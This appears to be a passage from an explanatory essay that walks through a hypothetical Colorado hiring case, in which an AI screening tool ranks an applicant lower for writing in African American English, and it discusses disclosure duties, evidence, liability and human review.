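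Suppose that in February 2027 a Black applicant for a warehouse job in Denver answers a screening question with "I be early for every shift". The employer ranks applicants with a tool that a software company built on another company's general-purpose model, and interviews the top 20. The applicant ranks 31st, but would have ranked 14th if the answer had been "I am always early".

The applicant cannot know this. The employer must disclose the tool and, after the rejection, describe its role and tell the applicant how to ask what kinds of data it used. If the applicant asks, "answers to screening questions" would be an accurate reply, but it would not reveal the problem. The employer sees only a list of names and scores. The software company could find the problem in an afternoon by submitting pairs of answers in SAE and AAE, and the model's developer could run a similar test without seeing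 the application.

To prove it, the applicant's lawyer would need to run both sentences through the version of the tool that made the decision. Colorado requires companies to keep records, which may include version numbers, for three years. It doesn't require them to keep old models running, and AI companies retire models quickly. If the version still exists, the move from 31st to 14th would be strong evidence that the dialect made the difference. The lawyer must then connect dialect with race. Overall selection rates may look harmless, as in the calculation above, so an expert would have to show that the tool penalises AAE generally and that most of the applicants it affects are Black. The employer could reply that the job requires standard English, but that argument is weak for a warehouse job, though stronger for one at a newspaper.

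If all this succeeds, the employer is liable for the decision under existing discrimination law, and so is the software company if the employer used the tool as intended. Colorado courts must divide the fault between them, and a contract in which either promises to cover the other's share is void. The model's developer is liable only if it knowingly supplied the model for such decisions. If it sells a general chatbot and its terms of use forbid using it for such decisions, it probably won't be liable, even if the bias began in the model's training.

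A human review could help sooner than a lawsuit. The reviewer must read the application, have the authority to change the outcome, and not simply defer to the score. A careful reviewer may notice that in that sentence the applicant promises exactly what a warehouse wants, but one who shares the model's bias against the dialect will confirm the ranking. A white applicant from rural Appalachia who also dropped 17 places because of dialect could ask for the same review, but would probably have no discrimination claim against anyone.
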